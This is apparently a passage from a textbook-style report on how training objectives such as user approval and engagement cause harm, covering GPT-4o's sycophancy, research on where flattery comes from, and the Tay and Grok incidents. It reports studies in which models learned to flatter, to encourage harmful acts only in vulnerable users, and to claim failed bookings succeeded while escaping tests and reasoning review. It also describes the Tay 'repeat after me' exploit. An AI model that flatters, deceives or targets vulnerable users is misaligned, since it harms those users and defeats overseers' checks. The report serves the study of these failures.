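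OpenAI and the employees agree that the company overruled testers because of A/B results. OpenAI says it trained the model partly on approval, while the employees say return visits helped determine which version was released. Neither says that OpenAI trained the model on return visits, so the evidence supports calling engagement a criterion for selecting the release, but not a training reward.

Rolling back the update did not fully remove the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused, or whether the April reward caused any of them.

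OpenAI already had some reason to be careful about treating heavy use as a success. In late 2024 it worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. As with companion chatbots, heavy use could be a cause of distress or a response to it.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less validating default model, GPT-5. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company looks at whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Revealed preference relies on the same assumption, and the April update is an example of how that assumption can fail.

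### Do people reward flattery?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had said yes, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

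The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to disagree. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined a conflict and read a single reply. Neither telling people that the advice came from an AI nor changing how warm or neutral its style was made a significant difference.

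Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings, or released the version people most wanted to return to, would end up with the chatbot that made people less willing to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions after one conversation, so the long-term effect on relationships is unknown.

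Ratings from everyday use give similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users tended to rate conversations with the chatbot Claude favourably even when those conversations could disempower them, for instance by distorting their beliefs. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better reply.

### How much of the flattery comes from human feedback?

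An experiment can show that people prefer flattery without showing that this preference is common in the data used to train chatbots. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three public datasets of people's choices between replies. An automated judge rated how strongly each reply agreed with the user. The table shows how often people preferred the reply that agreed with the user more.

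| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, from users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, from annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is modest, and some of it is healthy, because agreeing with a correct statement is not flattery. It is more worrying when the user is wrong. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer agreement.

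RLHF can still turn a modest preference into a large one, as in the earlier example of the 100 raters. In HH-RLHF, setting ties aside, people preferred the more agreeable reply with odds of 1.43 to 1. If a reward model learned exactly this preference, the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies would appear 85% of the time at β = 5. With the Community Alignment odds of 1.10 to 1, the figure would be 62%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism, in which the reward model learns to score agreement more highly and optimisation amplifies the preference.

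Other research traces part of the problem to earlier stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models, from the raw text predictor to the finished chatbot, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They distinguished two behaviours:

- Deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every raw model already did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source.
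- Abandoning an answer when the user objects without giving a reason. Raw models mostly kept their answers, and every later version gave way more often than the raw model it came from.

Developers had trained some of the later versions only to imitate sample replies, before any training on preferences. Optimising for approval therefore cannot be the only cause of the second behaviour, although the people or models that wrote the sample replies may themselves have tended to give way.

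Removing flattering examples from the training data may not prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model became more sycophantic when trained to prefer replies written by a sycophantic model, even though the data looked neutral. The signal was spread across the whole dataset, and a subset chosen to pass on as much sycophancy as possible had little more effect than a random one.

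Information about the user can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

### Learning to single out vulnerable users

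A model given information about users can also learn to treat a few of them very differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In each of several rounds, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the model towards the liked ones and away from the disliked ones. They used four settings.

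| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
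| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

At first, all the simulated users could be won over in these ways. Williams and colleagues then made the first setting more realistic. Most users were now independent people who rewarded sound advice, and only 2% were dependent people who rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% but still gave the others appropriate advice.

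The reward explains why. Suppose that of 1,000 users, 980 approve only of sound advice and 20 only of encouragement.

| Strategy | Users who approve | Users harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 980 | 0 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 20 | 1,000 |
| Encouragement only for the 20 | 1,000 | 20 |

The targeted strategy earns the most approval, so training favours it if the model can distinguish the two kinds of user. In this experiment, a description of each user's character was enough, even when it did not call anyone gullible.

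The chatbot experiment combines uneven performance with harm learned from a proxy. Telling users apart solved the tablet maker's problem, but here it makes the harm possible. Personalisation helps when the proxy is sound for every group, but it harms a group whose approval is a poor guide to its interests.

This kind of harm is easy to miss in averages. The targeted strategy harms 2% of all users but 100% of the vulnerable ones, and someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users. Reading the model's written reasoning didn't help detect the harm either, because it almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

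Two precautions had mixed results. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But with the faulty booking tool, the chatbot then made subtler attempts to put the user off the trip instead of lying outright.

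The main weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic, but argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real people would react similarly. Cheng and colleagues' experiments make it plausible that some people would react this way to flattery, but give little reason to think they would do so when encouraged to use drugs. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour when all users could be won over. Nobody has shown that a commercial chatbot singles out vulnerable users in this way.

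### Training models to win an audience

The same pressure applies when a model writes for the public instead of for one user. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained a Qwen and a Llama model, each with about eight billion parameters, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters with different biographies. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, the audience voted, and training made the winning message more likely. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

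After training, the models usually won more votes than the originals. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Content flagged | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
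| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The best-known result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. This was a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so winning votes did not always require it. In the sales test, the training method that raised sales by 6.3% increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The paper's summary lists that sales gain beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which came from a different training method.

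The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose. On average, disinformation in election messages did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the model had become more persuasive to humans, but not that real audiences would have rewarded its false claims. El and Zou point out that real people can use outside knowledge to penalise fabrication. Their main comparison is between the trained models and the models before this training. Comparing the trained models with others trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the increase came from pleasing the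 audience and how much from the extra training itself.

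## Deciding whether the objective caused an incident: Tay and Grok

OpenAI later acknowledged that it had added a reward for users' approval before GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025. Investigators seldom get such a clear lead. After a chatbot posts abuse in public, they may have only screenshots and a company statement. The explanation that the company built the chatbot for engagement fits almost any consumer product, so to test it, investigators have to compare it with other possible causes of the abuse.

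### A procedure for diagnosis

1. Describe the behaviour precisely. "The bot became racist" could mean that it repeated racist text on request, agreed with racist users, or gave racist answers to ordinary questions. Count each kind separately.
2. List the candidate causes, including dull ones such as a leftover feature.
3. Write down what each cause predicts that the others don't.
4. For each cause, ask what would have happened if only that one had been different. The best evidence comes from changing one thing and running the system again on the same inputs. Failing that, look for a related product that shared some of the causes but not others.
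5. Check whether several causes had to be present together.

The table applies the third and fourth steps to a chatbot.

| Candidate cause | What it predicts | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A built-in function | Abuse when users invoke the function, from the first minute | The same bot with the function switched off |
| Learning from users after launch | Abuse that grows over time and reaches people who did nothing to provoke it | A copy frozen at launch |
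| The original training data | Abuse from the start, even in reply to ordinary questions | The same model trained on cleaner data |
| Instructions given to the finished model | Abuse that starts when the instructions change and stops when they go | The same model with and without them |
| The training objective | High-scoring kinds of abuse that become more common during training | Two models trained on the same data with different objectives |

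A missing filter belongs on the list too, since it can let through abuse from any of these sources.

The fifth step matters because blame can't be divided into percentages among causes that work together. Suppose a bot repeats anything on command, and 1,000 hostile users each make it post one insult. Removing either the command or the hostile users would prevent every insult, so each cause accounts for all 1,000. But if either of two features would have been enough to produce the abuse, removing one at a time changes nothing, and a careless investigator will conclude that neither was a cause.

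The objective is the hardest cause to test because changing it means training the system again, whereas switching off a command may take a minute. Outsiders usually can't retrain the system, so they rely on documents and related products.

### Tay's launch and withdrawal

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging services, Kik and GroupMe, on 23 March 2016. The bot wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American woman, for an audience aged 18 to 24. It sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), or about 100 a minute. Some of them denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler or called for genocide. Others abused women, including the game developer Zoë Quinn, who was already a target of online harassment. Microsoft took the bot offline and deleted many of the tweets.

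Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that the team had installed filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. He said Microsoft took full responsibility for the oversight, but he did not name the vulnerability. On 30 March Tay briefly returned and tweeted at great speed. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft said it had put the bot back online by accident during testing.

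A company in this position has an interest in blaming an attack, because that sounds better than admitting to a poor design. In this case there is good outside evidence that the attack happened, and it suggests what the vulnerability was.

### What the repeat function explains

Tay would repeat whatever text a user supplied after the words "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to provoke an antisemitic remark, but Tay declined to comment on such issues. The same user then gave the repeat command, and Tay complied. The bot, the user and the subject were the same, so the command very probably caused the change in Tay's response.

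The timing fits as well. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced the attack through 4chan, a message board with a section popular among trolls (people who provoke others for amusement). A thread about Tay opened there at 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours, users baited the bot more or less at random, which amused them but, in the blogger's view, did not corrupt it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the command by chance, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. The blogger acknowledges having had no access to Tay's code.

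Users also sent a picture of Hitler to a second function, which circled a face in a photograph and added a message. The Smerity.com post *TayAndYou* notes that the messages came from a small set, so users could easily produce an offensive combination of picture and message.

It is unclear how much of the abuse was copied, because the published accounts give no count. In reports reproduced in the AI Incident Database, The Verge attributes "many" of the nastiest tweets to copying, while Business Insider says that users obtained offensive comments this way in "some — but not all" cases. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that trolls found a back door and taught the bot nothing. It points out that The Guardian produced only a couple of counterexamples from nearly 100,000 tweets.

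The coverage repeatedly cites two replies that were apparently not copies. One user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space checked a saved copy of this thread and found no repeat command. According to New America, another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied that it was made up.

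These replies show that the command can't explain all the offensive tweets, but they don't show how common such replies were. If only one tweet in 1,000 had been an offensive answer to an ordinary question, there would have been 96 of them, enough to fill many screenshots. The public also saw only a selected sample of the tweets. Trolls wrote the copied text to be as shocking as possible, so copies could account for most of the worst tweets and still be a minority of the offensive ones.

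### Whether Tay learned the abuse from users

Before the launch, the Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets." In his apology, Lee also said the team had expected more interaction to improve the AI. When the abuse began, Microsoft said in an emailed statement printed by Snopes (2016) that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". Many reporters concluded that trolls had taught Tay to hate.

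"Learning" could mean several things here, though, and they predict different patterns of abuse:

- Using the current conversation. Tay could reuse a user's words in its next reply, and then forget them.
- Adapting to one person. Microsoft's website promised that chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A troll could then spoil Tay only for that troll.
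- Changing the shared model. Words from one user would alter the replies that everyone received.

Only the third would make Tay a bot that abused innocent strangers. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) reports that Microsoft designed Tay to incorporate text from its interactions with users, but objects to calling this learning.

Good evidence of the third kind would identify a source and show that its effect spread to other people and lasted, as in one small case. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose chatbot became casually racist a day or two after it went live. The logs showed that the racism came from one especially vitriolic person. The bot kept making racist remarks in other conversations, and still did so occasionally some months later.

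Nobody appears to have traced anything similar for Tay. The same blogger first wrote that text from the repeat command had entered Tay's language system, where the bot could remix it later. The blogger withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding only tweets in which Tay repeated the text once and trolls then shared it. This is weak evidence that Tay did not learn from the command, because it was one person's search on a day when Microsoft was deleting tweets. However, the people who claim that Tay did learn this way have not produced examples.

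The uncopied replies may have come from older data. According to *TayAndYou*, the training data was toxic before the launch, and Tay may not have learned anything from its conversations that day. The post claims that most of the replies that drew attention were near-repeats of existing tweets, but it shows only one example, an apparently witty answer that duplicated somebody's tweet from a month earlier. Outsiders can't check the claim because Microsoft described the data only as anonymised public data, along with material written by comedians. The Gervais reply looks like the output of a system that joins words which often occur together, and it could have come from old data or from that day's conversations. Microsoft could have tested this by putting the same question to a copy of Tay from the morning of the launch, if it had kept one.

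### Whether Microsoft trained Tay for engagement

The engagement explanation rests partly on how Microsoft described Tay. Its statement to the press called Tay "a machine learning project, designed for human engagement", and its launch material, quoted in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016), described a bot "designed to engage and entertain people". New America's essay goes further, using a line from a CNBC article to say that without filters or competing values, whatever "maximizes engagement gets the attention of the bot and its followers".

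If Tay was optimised for engagement, its training or selection process should have favoured tweets that raised some measure of replies. Microsoft's phrase "designed for human engagement" doesn't establish this, because it may mean only that the bot was for talking to people. The company also said that Tay's aim was to "conduct research on conversational understanding", which is not a training objective. It declined to tell NPR (2016) how it had written Tay's algorithm. There seems to be no published training objective for Tay, either in Microsoft's apology or in its researchers' later papers.

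A weaker version of the explanation, in which designers added Tay's repeat command to engage users, has more support. Chatbots have repeated people's words to keep them talking since ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Ingram describes Tay's repetition of users' statements as a way of engaging them, and Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, place Tay in the same tradition. If that is why the command existed, an engagement aim lay behind the function that did the most damage, but the cause would be a designer's decision and need not have involved optimisation. Even this is uncertain, as Exploring Possibility Space guesses that the command was left over from early development, when engineers wanted to put text into the bot and see the result. Identifying the cause matters because a team that blamed the training objective might retrain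 the bot and leave the command in place.

### How XiaoIce used conversation turns

The best evidence that Tay had an engagement objective comes from XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft had released in China in 2014 with the persona of a teenage girl. XiaoIce had about 40 million users by the time Tay launched, and Lee wrote that Tay was a first attempt to find out whether a similar bot would captivate Americans.

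Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, define the measure of success for such a bot as conversation-turns per session, or CPS:

CPS = total turns ÷ number of sessions

They write that a web search should take one turn and a personal assistant one to three, while a social chatbot should aim for ten or more. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) give a fuller account in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, where they say outright that they optimised the bot for long-term engagement, measured by expected conversation turns per session (CPS). Average CPS rose from 5 for the first version to 23 for the versions of 2016 to 2018. In their own study, conversations between people averaged 9.

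The measure entered XiaoIce's development in several places:

- A/B tests compared new versions by CPS and by the number of active users. In one test, a component that changed the subject when the user seemed bored raised CPS by 0.5.
- A ranking model chose among candidate replies. Its training labels gave 0 to a reply likely to end the conversation, 1 to one likely to keep it going and 2 to one likely to drive it.
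- For comments on users' photographs, the system set the labels automatically, according to how often users followed up on a comment.

Another component, a neural network that wrote new replies, was trained in the ordinary way, to raise the probability it gave to the replies in its data. It therefore learned to imitate those replies and was not rewarded for long conversations. If its data had contained abuse, it would have learned to produce abuse regardless of how much the team valued engagement.

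Zhou and colleagues also knew that people could game CPS. A bot that keeps answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may prolong a conversation, but users won't come back to the bot. They therefore averaged CPS over a long period, typically one to six months. They also put a 30-minute timeout on sessions for the sake of users' health.

All this makes an engagement objective for Tay more plausible. The same company built both bots for entertainment, one as a model for the other, and it openly optimised the first for long conversations. There are still good reasons not to treat the XiaoIce papers as a description of Tay:

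- They appeared two years later and describe a system that had changed. The neural reply generator, for instance, arrived with the version of August 2017.
- Tay may not have shared XiaoIce's technology. Brinkman and Grudin write that Microsoft released five such bots from 2014 to 2017 and that four were "siblings" built on the same technology. They list XiaoIce, Rinna in Japan, Zo in North America and Ruuh in India. Tay is the fifth.
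- Tay was online for 16 hours, so a measure averaged over months could not have steered it during the attack. Any effect of such a measure must have come from choices that Microsoft made before the launch.

XiaoIce's record also counts against the engagement explanation. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft had seen nothing like Tay's behaviour from its bots in China and Japan. If optimising turns per session were enough to produce abuse, the abuse should have appeared first in XiaoIce, the bot Microsoft is known to have optimised this way.

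The same comparison is evidence that learning from users isn't enough to cause such an incident. By 2018, XiaoIce was taking 70% of its replies from its own past conversations. But its team first removed exchanges with inappropriate content and kept only replies that suited the persona. New America also notes that free speech is more restricted in China, which would have limited both what users wrote and what they could gain by embarrassing the company. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the setting.

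### What happened to Zo

Zo, which Microsoft released in late 2016, makes a better comparison because it faced some of the same sort of users. Brinkman and Grudin describe it as focused on engagement, and it used XiaoIce's technology. Its index held more than 80 million pairs of statements and replies from public forums, and editors pruned it over time. After Tay, the team watched conversations in near real time and built a list of more than 100,000 trigger words and phrases. A user whose message contained one could get a stock reply or, after repeated attempts, a timeout.

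Members of 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, tested Zo with an organised six-day campaign to make it say offensive things. More than 900 people took part and posted almost 200,000 times. Staff noticed the campaign when the word "Tay" suddenly became common in users' messages. They learned the attackers' methods from the words that followed, blocked each one as it appeared, and fought off the attack.

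Zo, an engagement-focused bot, faced a large, organised group of trolls and did not repeat Tay's collapse. This is good evidence that safeguards matter a great deal. The comparison is not a clean test, because Zo chatted on messaging services, where an offensive reply is less visible than a tweet, and the two bots may have differed in other ways.

Zo's logs also provide the best reason to take the engagement explanation seriously. Brinkman and Grudin studied the complete records of 2,000 anonymous users and grouped the users by their apparent reason for talking to the bot. The table gives averages for some of these groups, and its first column shows each group's share of the people who stayed interested.

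| Reason for chatting | Share of users | Sessions | Exchanges per session | Total exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 31.2% | 4.0 | 17.7 | 60.0 |
| Trolling | 16.1% | 4.7 | 18.9 | 72.2 |
| Games and other skills | 11.9% | 3.3 | 7.5 | 40.0 |
| Friendship | 5.1% | 12.2 | 22.8 | 187.6 |
| Simulated girlfriend | 2.1% | 10.2 | 40.4 | 224.2 |

Trolls came back slightly more often than people who wanted to chat, and had sessions about 7% longer. A system rewarded only for the number of conversational turns would earn slightly more from trolls, and nothing for discouraging them. An engagement objective could therefore have made a bot more welcoming to trolls. The logs contain no evidence that this happened to Tay, or that trolls stayed longer when Zo gave them what they wanted.

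The logs also show that different measures of "engagement" can conflict. Among the 10% of users with the most sessions, the average session was shorter than usual, and among the 10% with the longest sessions, people returned less often. Suppose one person has two sessions of 50 exchanges and another has 20 sessions of 5. Both have 100 exchanges with the bot, but a developer maximising turns per session (CPS) would prefer the first user, and one maximising return visits would prefer the second. This is a correlation, and the friendship and girlfriend groups scored high on both measures, so longer conversations do not necessarily drive people away. XiaoIce's team also found that the measures can diverge. In a test on the Chinese network Weibo, a module for recognising users' emotions made no significant difference to CPS, while the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million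 in three months.

Anyone who blames an engagement objective should therefore say how it measured engagement, because a bot that maximises the length of a conversation may treat a troll quite differently from one that maximises the chance that the user returns the next day.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to posts on X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that afternoon and published an explanation on 12 July.

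xAI said that an update late on 7 July had restored outdated instructions, which stayed in force for about 16 hours, and that the underlying language model was not at fault. It tested the instructions by removing them one at a time, and blamed several. One told Grok to be frank and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, another to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

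This is more than Microsoft disclosed about Tay, and the method was the right one for the question. But "keep it engaging" is an instruction, which differs from a training objective. A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply, which can be written as

P(reply | instructions, thread; θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Training on an objective changes θ, and the change remains in every later conversation. An instruction is text that the finished model receives along with the thread, and it leaves θ alone. Delete the sentence and its direct effect ends with the next reply. Nor does an instruction measure anything. Nobody has to count likes or replies for Grok to follow it, and Grok gets no reward if a post attracts them. The model applies whatever sense of "engaging" it acquired in training.

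Something in Grok's training may therefore have contributed to the incident. Many chatbots could receive the words "keep it engaging" without praising Hitler. Giving the same instructions to another company's model would help show whether the wording is dangerous in general, and giving them to earlier versions of Grok would help show whether a particular stage of training made the difference. xAI's statement reported neither test, and it doesn't show that the company had trained Grok on a measure of engagement.

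The historian Angus Johnston, whom TechCrunch quoted, called xAI's explanation easily falsified. He pointed to a widely shared example in which Grok introduced antisemitism into a thread with no earlier bigotry and persisted while several users objected. If he is right, the instruction to match the tone of a thread can't explain that case. The instruction about political correctness still could, so the example counts against only part of xAI's account.

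Another instruction was also a possible cause. A few days before the incident, xAI had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted the line on 8 July, but later blamed the outdated instructions. Musk instead emphasised that Grok had been too compliant with users and too eager to please. An instruction xAI had chosen deliberately would be more embarrassing for the company than one that returned by accident, which is a reason to want figures as well as its explanation.

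xAI published none. Removing instructions one at a time can also mislead when they work together. Three instructions can be present or absent in eight combinations. The rate of abusive replies in all eight, on the same set of threads, would show whether "keep it engaging" did harm alone, only alongside the line about political correctness, or hardly at all.

### Verdicts on the causes

The table shows how strong the evidence is that each cause contributed. "Established" means that the abuse in question would almost certainly not have appeared without that cause.

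| Cause | Tay | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or mirroring users | Established for many of the worst tweets, though not for all | Probable where threads were already hostile, but it can't explain Johnston's example |
| Lasting changes learned from hostile users | Possible, with no traced example | Unlikely, if xAI is right that the model itself was not at fault |
| Earlier training data | Plausible source of the uncopied replies | Possible and untested |
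| Engagement as a design aim or an instruction | Plausible reason for the repeat command | Probable contributor, on xAI's word |
| Engagement as a training objective | Unproven, and made more plausible by XiaoIce | Unproven |
| Weak safeguards | Established | Probable |

Tay's copied tweets also depended on hostile users, but a company that opens a bot to everyone on Twitter has to expect them. Microsoft could have prevented most of those tweets by removing the command or filtering its output, whatever objective it had used in training.

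Engagement as a training objective has a low grade because evidence is missing, so the grade could change. For Tay, the most useful records would be the 96,000 tweets matched with the messages that prompted them, and the rule Microsoft used to train Tay and choose its replies. Even if that rule rewarded turns per session, investigators would still need to show that a version trained without the reward behaved better under the same attack.

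## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

A remedy has to match the reason the objective did harm. The table pairs four common causes with a remedy for each.

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Train on a label closer to the target | Collecting the new label | Direct assessments would still pick different people |
| Neglected group | Train for the worst-off group | Larger losses for everyone else | The group does better on training data but not on new data |
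| Over-optimised proxy | Limit the optimisation or change the reward | Some real gains forgone | The proxy rises while a separate measure of the target stalls |
| Missing penalty for harm | Subtract harm from the reward, or cap it | Less engagement | Recorded harm falls but independent checks find as much as before |

Changing the label is the first remedy to consider because the others leave it unchanged. For example, training for the worst-off group would not have helped the 200 patients whose costs the model already predicted perfectly. But a better label is still a proxy. If a hospital allocated care by the number of recorded conditions, its doctors would have a reason to record more of them.

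### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all users. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max(L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and L₁ to Lₘ are the average losses of the m groups. For the tablet maker with one shared text size v, the two groups' losses were v² and (10 − v)². The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, so the setting moves from 1 to 5. Each group's loss is then 25, and the average rises from 9 to 25. The average rises because the loss falls by 56 for each person with poor eyesight but increases by 24 for each of the other users, and there are nine times as many of them.

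In return, the company is protected if its mix of users changes. At a setting of 5, the average loss is 25 whatever the mix. At a setting of 1, it is 9 today but would be 41 if half the users had poor eyesight. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues derive the formula from this idea in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They train for the worst possible mix of groups, which always consists entirely of the worst-off group.

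Worst-group training can favour the wrong group when one group is harder to predict. Suppose tastes in the majority vary so much that its loss is v² + 100, where the extra 100 is noise that no value of v can remove. Both groups then have a loss of 100 at v = 0, and any increase in v raises the majority's loss. Worst-group training would therefore choose 0, which is worse for people with poor eyesight than the 1 that ordinary training would still choose. A team can guard against this by subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss that a model built for that group alone could reach. This brings the setting back to 5, but the team has to estimate those lowest losses.

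### When a neglected group leaves

Poor service can shrink a group, which then has even less weight in the next round of training. Suppose the tablet maker starts with 900 users with ordinary eyesight and 100 with poor eyesight, and resets the text size every year to minimise average squared error. Each year, 1% of a group leaves for each point of loss, while another 90 people with ordinary eyesight and 10 with poor eyesight join.

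| Year | Users with poor eyesight | Their share | Shared setting | Their loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 1.0 | 81 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 29 | 2.9% | 0.29 | 94 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.1% | 0.11 | 98 | 1.1 |

The average loss falls by almost 90% because the unhappy users have left. A team that watched only this figure would think the product was improving. With the setting at 5, a quarter of each group would leave every year and the minority's share would stay at 10%. But the company would have 850 customers after one year instead of 1,010, so it can't assume that fairness will cover its cost.

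*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can happen even to groups that start out equal. In one of its examples, half the users want a setting of −1 and half want 1, so training picks 0. If the share of users who stay is e^(−loss), this balance is unstable. When one side happens to have slightly more users, the setting moves towards them, people on the other side leave, and the setting moves further. In a simulated classification task, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, and after 500 rounds one had almost disappeared.

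Many services don't know which group each user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore train on the size of the loss alone, by minimising the average of

max(0, loss − η)²

Examples with a loss below the threshold η count for nothing, and those far above it count heavily. A badly served group gets more weight even though nobody has named it. The guarantee behind the method is that, for any group making up at least a share α of users,

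group's average loss ≤ C × √(average of max(0, loss − η)²) + η

where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1). Pushing down the right-hand side therefore limits the loss of every group of that size. The limit is loose when α is small, since C is about 13 for a group of 10% and 140 for a group of 1%.

The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete system, using 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English. A thousand online workers used the system to copy out tweets, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. In a simulation based on their answers, median satisfaction for African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The researchers assigned the dialects to the workers and did not test the system over repeated rounds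 with real users leaving, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how a product would perform in use.

The experiment also showed that the loss was an imperfect proxy for user satisfaction. Satisfaction was higher for the minority dialect, apparently because users valued help with slang more than with common words. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that bad data or an attacker can also cause high losses, and their method would give those examples more weight too. They advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with high losses may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

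### Making it work in large networks

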